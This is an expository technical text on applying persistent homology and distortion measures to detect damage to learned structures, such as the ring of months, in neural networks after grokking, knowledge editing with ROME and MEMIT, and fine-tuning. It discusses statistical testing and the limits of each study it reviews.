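Landmark methods choose a small set of representative points and build the complex on those. In a witness complex, the remaining points help decide which landmarks to join. The simplest landmark method ignores the remaining points, so it can miss damage to them. If the landmarks are February, April, June and the other even-numbered months, the loop appears at 1.000 and disappears at 1.732 whether July is on the ring or at its centre.

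Other work tries to handle large point clouds directly. *The Flood Complex* (2025) scales persistent homology to millions of points. With activations, however, the number of dimensions can be as much of an obstacle as the number of points. The alpha complex has far fewer triangles than the Vietoris-Rips complex, but it requires dividing the space into a cell around each point, which is impractical in 4,096 dimensions.

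### Choosing where to look

The analyst must first choose the concepts, prompts, layers and token position. Fay and colleagues used layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32 of Mistral 7B. Sampling these layers would have detected both month loops that Gardinazzi and colleagues found in that model, at layers 5 to 14 and 21 to 32, but would have missed damage confined to layers 17 to 23.

Fay and colleagues suggest finding informative layers without labels by looking for those where a topological feature varies most across all the samples. For the total persistence of loops, four of the five highest peaks in variance matched the places where ordinary and attacked prompts differed most. This match is partly circular, since the samples included both kinds of prompt and a large difference between them adds to the variance. The method would also favour changes that affect many inputs.

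Putting thousands of concepts into a single cloud avoids having to choose among them, but it shrinks the measured effect of damage to any few. Suppose the twelve months are part of a cloud of 4,096 concepts, and the other 4,084 are all at a distance of 2 from one another and from every month. Swapping March and September then changes only 16 of 8.4 million distances. The distortion *R* is 0.0008, compared with 0.375 for the months alone, and is well below the 0.016 that noise produced in two measurements of an undamaged ring.

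SRTD-lite works better because unchanged points add nothing to it. The swap still scores 2.276, and the two longest bars, at 0.896 each, correspond to March and September. The total is less useful because the other 4,084 concepts would add just as much if each of their bars grew by only 0.0006. In a broad cloud, developers should therefore look at the individual bars.

Alternatively, the developer can test many small groups of related concepts, such as months, weekdays or family relations, which takes far less computation. Dividing 4,092 concepts into 341 groups of twelve leaves about 75,000 possible triangles, compared with 11.4 billion for a single cloud of 4,096. However, someone has to think of each group, and an update may damage relations that nobody listed.

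Using small groups also brings back the multiple-testing problem. With 100 groups in each of 32 layers, there are 3,200 tests, and each needs a *p*-value of about 0.000016 or less to be significant. Malhotra and colleagues compared three fine-tuning objectives with three training runs each. Nine runs can be divided into three sets of three in 1,680 ways, so the smallest *p*-value their test can give is about 0.0006, which is too large to meet the stricter threshold however large the effect is.

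The Holm-Bonferroni correction, which Malhotra and colleagues used for exploratory tests, is slightly more lenient than the plain Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/3,200, the next with 0.05/3,199, and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. When only a few groups are damaged, the results hardly differ from those of using 0.05/3,200 throughout.

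In one of their analyses across layers, Fay and colleagues used a false-discovery-rate correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged results. In the most common version, the *k*-th smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05*k*/3,200. If an update damages 40 of the 3,200 combinations, the threshold can rise to about 0.0006, but if it damages only a single ring in one layer, the threshold stays at about 0.000016.

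Another approach needs less computation and uses only the highest score from each complete check. The developer measures the unmodified model against itself 19 times, with new sentences each time. Because some groups and layers are noisier than others, the developer puts the 3,200 scores from each check on a common scale before recording the highest. Flagging the update only if its highest score exceeds all 19 keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 1 in 20 for the whole check. This method also accounts for the tendency of neighbouring layers to give similar results. It requires running the model about 20 times as often, which is manageable for a small model but takes a lot of computation for a large one.

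The two designs can also work together. A developer could compute SRTD-lite on a broad cloud, take the concepts behind the ten longest bars, and test the groups they belong to with new sentences. With ten tests, each needs a *p*-value of only 0.005. The sentences must be new because the developer chose these concepts for their high scores in the first measurement, and some of those scores will be due to chance. This approach can find damage only if its bar is among the ten longest. The bar for July's move to the centre is only 0.482 long, and in a cloud of thousands, harmless changes could easily produce ten longer ones.

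## Tests where the correct structure is known

Nobody knows for certain which shapes a trained language model's representations should contain. Researchers therefore train small networks on invented tasks whose rules determine which relations a network has to learn. They can then check whether persistent homology detects a known structure as it forms, and whether a network that loses the structure also loses the ability that depends on it. So far, separate studies have addressed these two questions. The studies of formation used barcodes, while the main study of loss used distances between pairs of points.

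### A ring that forms during training

Adding months is an example of modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed value *p* (12 for the months). Small networks often learn modular addition through a process called grokking. They quickly memorise the sums in the training set but fail on all the others. Then, after thousands more training steps, they suddenly start getting the others right.

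In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) used persistent homology to follow this process. They used three values of *p* (113, 149 and 197) and trained each network on 20 to 30 per cent of the *p*² possible sums, testing it on the rest. Some networks were two-layer transformers, the type behind current language models, and the others were plain feed-forward networks with three hidden layers. The researchers trained each network for 60,000 steps, saved a copy every 500 steps, and repeated every setting with five random seeds.

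They computed barcodes for the activations after each layer and for the token embeddings, the vectors the network assigns to the numbers before any processing. With *p* = 197, the embeddings form a cloud of 197 points in 128 dimensions.

While the transformer was only memorising, its longest loop had a persistence of about 0.08. When the transformer began to generalise, the persistence rose sharply and settled at 0.20 to 0.25. Networks with more training data generalised earlier, and their loops appeared earlier too. With 30 per cent of the sums, this happened around step 15,000 to 20,000, and with 20 per cent around step 35,000 to 45,000. In the feed-forward network, the persistence of the longest loop rose from 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35 in the embeddings, and to between 0.4 and 0.5 in the third hidden layer.

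These lengths cannot be compared with the 1.214 for the ring of months, because Tang and colleagues centred and normalised each cloud first. The shape is also more complicated than a single ring. Networks that learn modular addition usually place each number on several circles at once. On a circle with frequency *f*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*fa*/*p*, so counting from 0 to *p* goes round the circle *f* times. The transformer's embeddings came to concentrate on a few frequencies. Several circles can produce several loops, which may be why shorter, regular bars appeared beside the longest one.

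The frequency also determines the order of the numbers around the circle. If we place the twelve months with *f* = 5, they form an evenly spaced ring, but January sits between June and August. Addition works as well on this ring as on the calendar ring, because moving on by one month always means turning by the same angle. The two rings have identical barcodes, but the distortion *R* between them, which compares the distances between the same concepts in two clouds, is 0.577, higher than the 0.375 for swapping March and September. A detector that requires calendar order would therefore raise a false alarm on a network that had learned another valid ring.

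The barcode doesn't show whether the numbers are in the correct order around the loop, so that needs a separate check. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, ran one on modular arithmetic with *p* = 97. In their embeddings, too, the longest loop was negligible at first and grew sharply when the network generalised. The correlation between each number's angle on the ring and its correct place in the cycle approached 1. They also tested whether combining the positions of *a* and *b* gave the position of *a* + *b*, and the error fell to almost zero.

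Their work appeared shortly before that of Tang and colleagues and used a very different main network, a 48-layer transformer. It supports the finding independently and is not a replication, but the agreement makes it less likely that the loop is a quirk of one set-up.

### Whether the loop tracks learning

To rule out long training alone as another explanation for the loop, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10 per cent shuffled, the transformer still generalised and the loop still appeared. With 20 per cent or more, the transformer failed to generalise within 60,000 steps, and the rise in persistence also faded.

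They also report that, in the first layer, Spearman's correlation between the longest loop and test accuracy fell from 0.81 with 5 per cent of the labels shuffled to 0.09 with 20 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an accuracy that hardly changes can't correlate strongly with anything. The fading of the loop itself is more convincing. In the feed-forward network, the correlation fell more slowly. In the third hidden layer it was still 0.56 with half the labels shuffled, and it disappeared only when all of them were.

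Which summary of the barcode to use, and in which layer, turned out to matter a great deal. These are the average correlations with test accuracy when no labels were shuffled:

| Place in the network | Longest loop | Total persistence of loops |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, embeddings | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Transformer, layer 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Transformer, layer 2 | −0.23 | 0.80 |
| Feed-forward network, embeddings | 0.49 | −0.36 |
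| Feed-forward network, third hidden layer | 0.76 | −0.72 |

As accuracy improves, total persistence rises in the transformer and falls in the feed-forward network. An alarm for falling total persistence would therefore work in the transformer but go off in the feed-forward network when it was learning well. The longest loop is a more consistent indicator, but it fails in the transformer's second layer.

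With 10 per cent of labels shuffled, the total persistence of H0 in the transformer's embeddings correlated more strongly with accuracy (−0.91) than the longest loop did (0.69), even though this total reflects only how tightly the numbers are packed. Local intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many directions the cloud extends in around a typical point, also fell at the same time, from between 20 and 25 to about 5. Unlike these two measures, the loop gives a reason to think that the new arrangement is cyclic.

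For comparison, Tang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Sorting images into ten classes doesn't require a ring, and reassuringly, no dominant loop appeared. The longest loop grew slowly and noisily, while total persistence peaked between steps 25,000 and 50,000 and then declined. The barcode still changed throughout training, and those changes are hard to interpret without a known structure to compare it with.

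The timing also matters for damage detection. In the transformer, accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the matching changes appeared in the barcode. This lag spans only two saved copies of the model, so the estimate is rough, but it was consistent across runs. The feed-forward network showed almost no lag. Tang and colleagues suggest that the transformer first learns to get the sums right and then makes its representations more orderly.

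The lag could also come from the measurement. A ring may already exist while the embeddings still contain a lot of noise from memorisation, which would shorten its bar. Under either explanation, the transformer could do a good deal of modular addition before a clear loop appeared, so the absence of a loop is poor evidence that a model lacks the ability.

### Holes too small to find

Persistent homology can also miss a hole that definitely exists. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, studied modular addition with *p* = 59, where they could work out the correct shapes mathematically. Neurons in the first layer respond roughly as

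cos(2π*fa*/*p* + φ) + cos(2π*fb*/*p* + ψ),

where φ and ψ are constants that the neuron learns. If φ equals ψ in every neuron, the activations for all pairs (*a*, *b*) fill a flat disc. If the two are independent, the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. By the time the network produces its answer, the points should lie on a circle or on an annulus, which is a disc with a hole in the middle.

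The researchers trained 100 networks for each combination of four architectures and one to three layers, and used Ripser to count the components, loops and cavities in clouds of 59² = 3,481 points. A disc has one component and no loops or cavities, a circle has one component and one loop, and a torus has one component, two loops and one cavity. The first layers mostly matched the theory. Three architectures gave discs, and the fourth, which feeds the two numbers in side by side instead of adding them, gave a torus.

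However, the method sometimes reported a disc at the output where there should have been a hole. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined some of these cases by hand and found a hole in every one, but its radius was too small for persistent homology to detect.

This follows from the calculation for the ring of months. If the inner edge of an annulus has radius *r* and neighbouring points are about *s* apart, the loop appears at a scale of about *s* and vanishes at about 1.73*r*. There is no bar once *r* is less than about 0.58*s*, and the bar becomes too short to stand out from the noise well before that. An update that shrinks a hole without filling it can therefore remove the loop from the barcode even though the network's answers are still in the right order around the hole.

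### Editing facts on a ring

Nishi and colleagues studied how representations lose structure rather than how they form it. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three random cyclic orders, so that neighbours in one order were usually far apart in the others. Each order had eight relations, one for each distance from one to four steps in each direction. One fact, for example, is that entity 567 is one step clockwise from entity 1154 in the first order.

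They trained a two-layer transformer on 100 million random walks through these facts. For many pairs of opposite facts, they included only one in the training data, to test whether the model could infer the other. Before any editing, the model recalled 94 to 99 per cent of the facts it had seen and inferred the missing opposites about as well. It also combined two relations correctly in 79 to 94 per cent of cases. For each relation, the activations after the second attention layer formed a ring in the right order.

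The researchers then edited single facts, mainly with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats one weight matrix *W* as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. For the entity in the edited fact, it computes a key *k*\* and a value *v*\* that makes the model give the new answer. It then replaces *W* with

*W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*),

where *C* is the average of *kk*ᵀ over ordinary keys. The new matrix returns exactly *v*\* for *k*\*. For any other key *k*, the output shifts in the same direction, *v*\* − *Wk*\*, by the fraction (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\* of the full distance. An edit therefore affects every entity whose key overlaps with *k*\*. Overlap is probably common in this model, since 2,048 entities have to share activations of only 24 numbers.

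MEMIT, its successor, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once. It also makes a smaller change when editing a single fact in a single layer. By the formula that Nishi and colleagues give, such an edit moves the output only *s*/(1 + *s*) of the way to its target, where *s* = *k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*.

Some of the edits were corrective, meaning they replaced a wrong answer with the right one. Even so, a corrective edit with ROME lowered recall by about 22 percentage points on average and accuracy on combinations of two relations by 30 to 32 points. Recall fell just as much in the two cyclic orders that the edit did not target.

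Nishi and colleagues tested counterfactual edits, which replace a right answer with a wrong one. They made 25 edits at each distance between the old and new answers on the ring. Recall fell by less than 2 points when the answers were one step apart, by about 67 points at two steps, and by 75 to 78 points at three or four steps.

### Distortion and accuracy

*R* rose with the distance of the edit as well. This table gives the loss in recall and then *R*, both for the cyclic order that played no part in the edit:

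| Editing method | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 67.0 points, 21.9 | 76.1 points, 26.5 | 77.9 points, 28.7 |
| MEMIT | 51.9 points, 7.5 | 64.0 points, 8.4 | 70.3 points, 7.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 47.5 points, 6.9 | 59.6 points, 7.6 | 66.1 points, 7.0 |
| PMET | 43.4 points, 6.1 | 44.3 points, 5.8 | 52.7 points, 6.3 |

For one-step edits with ROME, *R* was 1.8. Across the corrective edits, the correlation between *R* and the loss of accuracy had an *r*² of 0.905.

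The paper gives no unit for *R*, though its formula defines *R* as a plain ratio. On that reading, a cloud that keeps its overall size can't score above √2, or 1.41, however badly an edit scrambles it, because distances are never negative. An *R* of 21.9 would then mean that the cloud had grown to at least 21 times its original size, and most of the score would reflect growth. If the values are percentages, 21.9 means 0.219, which is less than the score for swapping two months out of twelve. Percentages fit the one-step edits better, since it would be strange for a model to lose under 2 points of accuracy after its distances had changed by 180 per cent.

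Under either interpretation, the edits changed far more than necessary. Moving one entity by four steps on an ideal ring of 2,048 entities gives an *R* of only 0.0002.

Growth on this scale would have a precedent. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) examines a known fault in ROME that can occur when the subject of an edit is a single token at the very start of the prompt. The denominator in the formula goes wrong, and the weight change differs from its normal size by three orders of magnitude. One such edit makes the whole model collapse. The entities in the model that Nishi and colleagues trained are also single tokens, but the researchers put random text before them when computing the keys, so this fault may not apply.

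The table also shows the limits of *R* as a measure of damage. For MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, *R* hardly changes between two and four steps, although recall falls by another 9 to 19 points. A single threshold would not suit every method either, because MEMIT's four-step edits reduce recall more than ROME's two-step edits do but have an *R* about a third as high. The *r*² of 0.905 comes from one editing method and one small model, and there is no reason to expect the same relationship for other methods or models.

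The paper's pictures of broken rings need even more caution. Nishi and colleagues made them with Isomap, which links each point to its neighbours, measures the shortest paths through these links, and draws a map that preserves those path lengths as well as it can. The raw maps were hard to read, because the ring folded over itself. To make them clearer, the researchers used the model's own outputs to decide which entities to include:

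1. They asked the unedited model for the neighbours of the entity in the edited fact.
2. They made the edit, and then asked the edited model about each of those neighbours.
3. They kept only the entities that the edited model gave as answers.

So the pictures depend partly on the model's accuracy. If an edit left the activations unchanged but made the model answer wrongly, step 3 would select a different set of entities, and the picture could look broken even though the ring was intact. The pictures are therefore not separate evidence that lost structure and lost accuracy occur together. The finding doesn't rest on them, though, because the raw maps also show the ring flattening and clumping after large edits, and *R* doesn't use Isomap.

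### Months and cities in language models

Nishi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the months of the year in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to insert false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. For example, January plus eight months is September, and the edits changed this to August, July or June. They made 36 edits for each size of error, in batches of four.

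As the error grew from one month to three, the ring of months in layer 19 became more distorted, and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, gradually fell. The ring broke up in the same way in Mamba 2.8B, a language model with a different architecture.

All 36 edits in a set move the answer back by the same number of months, so an ideal edit could have left the months in place and rotated only the answer, by 30 degrees for each month of the shift. Losing the ring was therefore an unnecessary side effect, and it counts as structural damage if the model used the ring.

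The experiment doesn't show whether it did. MMLU-Redux has little to do with months, and a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, does month arithmetic by ordinary addition. It would have been better to test whether the edited model still output August when asked which month comes after July.

Nishi and colleagues also tested a tree made up of five countries and the five largest cities in each. They used ROME on GPT-2 XL to move cities to other countries, such as Paris to Spain or the United Kingdom. Isomap's output did not look like a tree, even before the edits. In the two Paris examples, the cities and countries all collapsed inwards after the edit. Across the 25 cities, moving a city to the farthest country on the model's map gave an *R* on average 1.15 times as high as moving it to the nearest one. This agrees with the results for rings, but the effect is small, and the researchers call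 it preliminary.

### Whether the broken ring causes the loss

Nishi and colleagues call this breakdown "representation shattering" and propose that it explains why editing harms models. They argue that the link between geometry and accuracy is more than a correlation, because choosing a more distant answer comes close to manipulating the geometry directly, but they don't claim to have proved it. In a summary for a general audience, they describe shattering as a "practical warning signal" for risky edits.

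However, a more distant answer probably also needs a larger change to the weights, which could distort the ring and spoil the answers separately. *R* would then track accuracy even if the distortion didn't cause the errors. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) similarly attributes the decline under repeated ROME edits to noise that pushes the edited weights increasingly far from their original values. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare edits that change the weights equally but distort the ring to different degrees. They could also repair the ring and see whether accuracy recovers.

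Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, came close to the second test, although they were not studying shattering. They looked for a small set of weights in the edited layer that they could set to zero to undo an edit, so that the model again ranked the original fact above the new one. They used 3,000 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL to choose a single set covering 10 per cent of the layer. Setting those weights to zero also reversed 82 per cent of the edits they had not used to choose the set.

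Setting the weights to zero also reversed much of the general harm. The edits had raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and zeroing the weights lowered it to 25.7. When edits had pushed perplexity above a million, zeroing brought it back close to the original level.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts without erasing them. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit makes the edited layer's contribution to the new answer about 35 times as large as normal. Later layers then attend too strongly to this signal, and the model no longer outputs the original fact. If a ring breaks for the same reason, its structure may still be recoverable.

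However, they worked with facts about people and places and did not measure any ring. The repair also worked less well with MEMIT, where setting the weights to zero raised perplexity slightly further in all three models they tested. A direct test would break the ring of months with an edit, reverse the edit with their method, and measure the ring again.

Other researchers have so far built on the shattering hypothesis more than they have tested it. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the correlation with performance and assumes, as a working hypothesis, that the main directions of the activations stay roughly stable when editing goes well. *ManiEdit* (2026) is an editing method designed to protect the geometry. Even if such a method preserves a model's abilities, the geometry may not be the reason, because a gentler edit would also do less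 of every other kind of harm.

### What a barcode would have shown

No published study seems to apply persistent homology to a model after editing or unlearning. But the known properties of barcodes let us work out which of these findings they could have reproduced.

A barcode should detect a ring that breaks open or collapses into clumps, because the loop's bar would shrink or vanish. It would not detect entities swapping positions. Nishi and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that responds to such swaps. If their edits mostly scrambled the order of the entities, the barcode might have stayed the same while accuracy fell by 70 points.

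A barcode would not show the change that the edit was supposed to make to the cities. If the 25 cities form five tight groups, one per country, H0 has 20 short bars for merges within groups and four long ones for merges between them. Moving Paris from the French group to the Spanish one leaves those counts unchanged. The inward collapse would appear as generally shorter bars, unless the researcher rescaled the cloud first.

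A barcode could improve on *R* by separating growth from lost shape. Uniform growth leaves the ratio of a loop's birth to its death unchanged. Uneven growth is a more realistic case, because a ROME edit pushes the output for every key in a single direction. If the keys lie on a ring, the edited layer's output is a stretched ring with its points in the same order.

If 2,048 entities lie on a circle of radius 1 and the circle is stretched to about 32 times its width along one axis, *R*, read as a plain ratio, is about 22, close to the value for ROME's two-step edits. The loop is still easy to see in the barcode, where its bar runs from about 0.1 to 2.0, compared with 0.003 to 1.732 before the stretch. A ring that had shattered would have no such bar. The same *R* could therefore come from either a ring that a simple rescaling would repair or one that has shattered, and a barcode could distinguish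 the two.

Only a test could show whether the length of the loop would have predicted accuracy as well as *R* did. The grokking results are encouraging, but they come from networks that were gaining a ring. A ring may not disappear in the reverse of the way it formed, since an edit happens in one step and the ring in the embeddings took thousands.

Four edit distances, 25 edits and 24 relations make 2,400 clouds of 2,048 points. If each takes about as long as the 2.4 seconds that Ripser needed for a cloud of 2,000, computing all the barcodes would take less than two hours. To catch changes of order, the researchers should also compute SRTD-lite on the same clouds, and compare both with *R* on edits not used to set any threshold.

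## Fine-tuned language models, where the correct structure is unknown

In an invented task, researchers know which ring the network should contain. But when a developer trains a language model to give more helpful answers, the model is supposed to change, and nobody has a list of the relations that should survive. Several studies have tracked barcodes through such updates. They show when and in which layers the activations change shape, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the model lost anything.

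### A burst of change in the first steps

Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion), Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) and Mistral 7B. Phi-3 was already instruction-tuned, while the other three were base models, trained only to continue text. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The training data came from HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. The researchers trained each model on the preferred answers in three separate runs, one on helpful answers, one on harmless answers and one on a mixture.

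The researchers gave every saved copy of a model the same prompts, in three sets of 250, and built one point cloud per set at each of five layers. Their main results come from the fourth of these layers and from harmful requests. They measured the speed of change as the Wasserstein distance between the H1 barcodes of successive copies. Early in training, they saved a copy every 5 steps.

In every model, the speed rose, peaked and fell within this opening phase. It peaked at step 15 or 20 in Gemma, and at step 5 or 10 in Phi-3 and Mistral. Each step used 32 examples, so the fastest change came after 160 to 640 examples. The speed peaked earlier in the two larger models than in the two smaller ones, but four models from four families are not enough evidence that size was the reason.

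Malhotra and colleagues tested whether the change was concentrated early by calculating how much of it fell in the first third of the window. They then shuffled the saved copies into random orders and recalculated the share. The true order gave a significantly higher share in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data. The exception was Gemma on helpful data (*p* = 0.12).

Shuffling tests only the timing. Almost any quantity that changes quickly at first and then settles would pass, and many quantities follow this pattern during fine-tuning, including the training loss. The result is good evidence that the activations changed early, but not that the change was specifically topological or harmful.

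### Barcodes and outputs peak almost together

A detector would be more useful if the barcode changed before the model's behaviour did. Malhotra and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed between successive copies. The table gives the step at which the H1 barcode changed fastest, followed by the step at which the output did:

| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Mixed |
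|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 15, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10, 15 | 5, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 5, 10 | 10, 10 | 5, 10 |

The barcode peaked 5 steps earlier in five of the nine runs and at the same time in the other four. Copies of the model were saved every 5 steps, so this is the smallest lead the experiment could have shown. It gives little warning, and a developer can measure the output probabilities with less computation than the barcode.

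In other experiments, the model's behavior changed first. The bilingual model that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned on English stopped writing French before its representations of French degraded. In their study of grokking, Tang and colleagues found that the transformer's accuracy changed before its barcode did. Damage therefore won't necessarily appear in the barcode first.

Malhotra and colleagues also compared the barcodes with how often the models refused harmful requests. The three base models refused about 2 to 3 per cent of the time throughout, or one or two of the 60 prompts. Phi-3's rate rose to between 8 and 40 per cent, depending on the training data. They conclude that a base model can reorganise its activations while its behaviour looks the same. But the base models' next-token probabilities did change, so the refusal rate was probably too coarse to detect the change in behaviour.

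### Opposite directions, and a random cloud

Fine-tuning lowered the persistence entropy of H0 in the three base models, usually most with harmless data, and raised it in Phi-3. Malhotra and colleagues describe this as compression in the base models and enrichment in Phi-3, and attribute the difference to the starting point. That is plausible, but Phi-3 is the only instruction-tuned model in the study, and it differs from the others in design and original training data too.

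"Compression" is a misleading word here, because shrinking the whole cloud would not change the entropy. The bars have only become less equal in length, which can happen, for example, when some prompts clump together or a few move far from the rest.

The opposite signs are a problem for a detector, whatever their cause. A detector that looked for falling entropy would flag three of the models but not the fourth, even though all four had the same kind of training on the same data.

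A comparison with random data makes the entropy look even weaker. The Gaussian cloud with about 238 false loops, which came from this study, had as many points and dimensions as the real cloud. Its H0 entropy was about 5.07, close to the values for the fine-tuned models. This is the maximum for a subsample of 160 points, which has 159 bars and reaches an entropy of ln 159 ≈ 5.07 when they are all equal.

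Therefore, neither the entropy of a single cloud nor the presence of a few hundred loops is enough to distinguish a language model from noise. Malhotra and colleagues accept this and argue that the useful signal lies in how all the numbers in their barcode summary change together. But their random cloud is an easy comparison because it is equally wide in every direction, which real activations usually are not.

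### Simpler measures show the same burst

Malhotra and colleagues also tracked three simple statistics of the same clouds: the movement of the average activation, the total variance and the mean distance between points. All three showed the early burst, so a developer who only wanted to know when a model was changing fastest could use them instead of the barcode.

In Gemma, changes in the average and the variance had settled by about step 35, while the H1 barcode kept changing at a higher rate. Phi-3 showed the same pattern. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that persistent homology tracks a continuing reorganisation that the simple statistics don't capture.

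Random jitter could produce the same tail. If each of 250 activations moves slightly in a random direction, most of the movement cancels in the average, which moves only about a sixteenth as far as a typical activation. But Wasserstein distance adds up the small changes in hundreds of bars. Jitter would keep changing the barcode for as long as training continued, even if the prompts kept their arrangement.

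The three simple statistics are weak baselines because they ignore which point belongs to which prompt. The distortion *R* would be a better comparison, since it keeps that information and is also sensitive to jitter. If *R* stabilized while the barcode kept changing, the case for topology would be much stronger.

### Three kinds of training data, one barcode

A detector has to tell harmful updates from harmless ones. In the early phase, the barcodes failed at the much easier task of telling apart training runs on different data.

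The researchers summed the squared differences between the barcode summaries for the three kinds of data over all the saved copies. With one run for each kind, they could not test this total for significance, because relabelling the runs leaves it unchanged. They therefore repeated the early phase in three of the models, using three random seeds for each kind of data, and compared the true grouping of the nine runs per model with random groupings. The *p*-values were 0.998 for TinyLlama, 0.92 for Gemma and 0.93 for Mistral.

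These values are suspiciously high. If the kind of data made no difference and the runs were otherwise unrelated, all three *p*-values would exceed 0.92 only about once in 2,000 times. Differences in initialisation or data order between random seeds probably changed the barcode more than the choice between helpful and harmless answers did. Each kind of data had one run per seed, so the effects of the seeds cancelled out in the true grouping but not in most of the random ones.

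Malhotra and colleagues report that the three kinds of data separate by the end of training. In Gemma, a few H1 features differed by one to two standard deviations between the two most distinct kinds. But the repeated runs covered only the early phase, so the final differences have no valid significance test. The researchers describe the differences across the whole summary as modest, with wide confidence intervals. All three kinds of data moved the summary in much the same direction and differed mainly in how far they moved it.

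Treating the overlapping subsamples as independent pushed the *p*-values at the end of training far below 0.05, which would have hidden this uncertainty. An automated check could easily contain the same error.

### Fine-tuned image networks

A study of image networks gives some idea of where fine-tuning changes the barcode. In *Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures*, Świder (2024) compared three versions of ResNet50, a 50-layer network: one with random weights, one trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, and the ImageNet version after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images. Świder computed a barcode for each class at several depths, measured the bottleneck distance between every pair of barcodes, and drew the results as two-dimensional maps.

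In the early layers, the barcodes of the ImageNet version and the fine-tuned version formed one cluster, well away from those of the random network. The two versions began to separate towards the middle layers and were clearly apart in the deeper ones. In a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the two versions similarly overlapped in the second block and had separated by the seventh in H0 and H1. A developer with limited computing time should therefore sample the middle and late layers more densely than the early ones.

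In the last stage of ResNet50, the H0 barcodes of the ImageNet version lay close to those of the network with random weights, although the ImageNet version can recognise a thousand kinds of object and the random one can recognise none. The barcodes of the fine-tuned version lay apart from both. At least on this map, a barcode that resembled the original would not have shown that the network still worked.

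Świder also measured how much barcodes vary in an unchanged network. In the last convolutional layer of VGG19, an older image network, the H1 barcodes of two separate samples from the same class differed by 0.048 on average. The average across all pairs, including those from different classes, was 0.05. The choice of images therefore affected the barcode almost as much as the choice of class.

Using more images did not fix this. Świder compared barcodes from 50 to 475 images of a class with the barcode from all 500. For loops and cavities in VGG19, the distance fell slightly as the number of images rose to about 250, then stayed level, even when the smaller set contained nearly all of the 500. Bottleneck distance depends on the single worst match, so a few missing images can determine it. The number of bars also grew with the number of images, and Świder recommends comparing only point clouds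 of equal size.

### More order after fine-tuning

In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) used Mapper to examine RoBERTa-Large, a text model similar to BERT, before and after it was fine-tuned to recognise offensive tweets. Five people had labelled each tweet, so the researchers could separate clear cases, where all five agreed, from ambiguous ones, where the vote was three to two.

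After fine-tuning, tweets within a connected piece of the Mapper graph more often had the same label, and so did neighbouring nodes. The improvement was smallest for the ambiguous tweets. The graphs consisted of many separate regions, most of them dominated by one class, rather than simplifying into one offensive and one inoffensive region.

The order followed the model's predictions much more closely than the human labels. This table gives the percentage of connected pieces in which at least 90 per cent of the tweets had the same label:

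| Agreement among the five people | By the model's prediction | By the majority human label |
|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 98.0 | 31.5 |
| Four to one | 98.0 | 54.8 |
| All five | 99.5 | 81.8 |

The high figures for predictions are not very surprising, because Rair and colleagues took the activation that feeds directly into the classifier, where nearby points nearly always get the same prediction. The low figure for ambiguous tweets is more informative, because it shows that a graph can be tidy even when the labels are mostly mixed.

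More order therefore does not necessarily mean better learning. Rair and colleagues acknowledge that the gains could also come from overfitting or from a collapse of the features. The tweets were about COVID-19, the 2020 US election or racial justice. If fine-tuning had merged these topics within each class, the graph would look just as ordered when coloured by offensiveness, even though the model had lost the distinctions between topics. Colouring the graph by topic before and after fine-tuning would reveal the loss.

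The graphs also depend on the settings. Rair and colleagues chose 40 ranges with 30 per cent overlap after inspecting the results, because more than 50 ranges fragmented the graph and fewer than 30 hid the detail. They found the same trends with six filter functions and several other models, and they advise using Mapper graphs only to compare conditions.

### Why these studies cannot give error rates

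Calculating a detection rate or a false-alarm rate requires knowing which updates were damaging, and none of these three studies includes that information. If a significant early burst counts as an alarm, 11 of the 12 runs by Malhotra and colleagues triggered one, but these could be correct detections, false alarms or a mixture of the two.

Performance scores don't make up for the lack of a known correct structure. An image network that improves on CIFAR-100 may have lost some of what it learned from ImageNet, and only a test on the ImageNet classes would reveal the loss. That test would not show whether the loss came from damaged relations among the classes or from something simpler, such as an output layer that no longer matches the network's representations.

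The number of updates tested also matters. If a detector raised no alarms on 12 updates known to be harmless, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5 per cent would take 59 harmless updates with no alarms. Malhotra and colleagues' method takes little enough compute for an experiment of that size on small models, but establishing that all 59 updates are harmless would be difficult.

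### Compression

Compression comes closer to providing a label, because developers want a compressed model to behave exactly like the original. Any loss of relations that the original used is therefore unintended.

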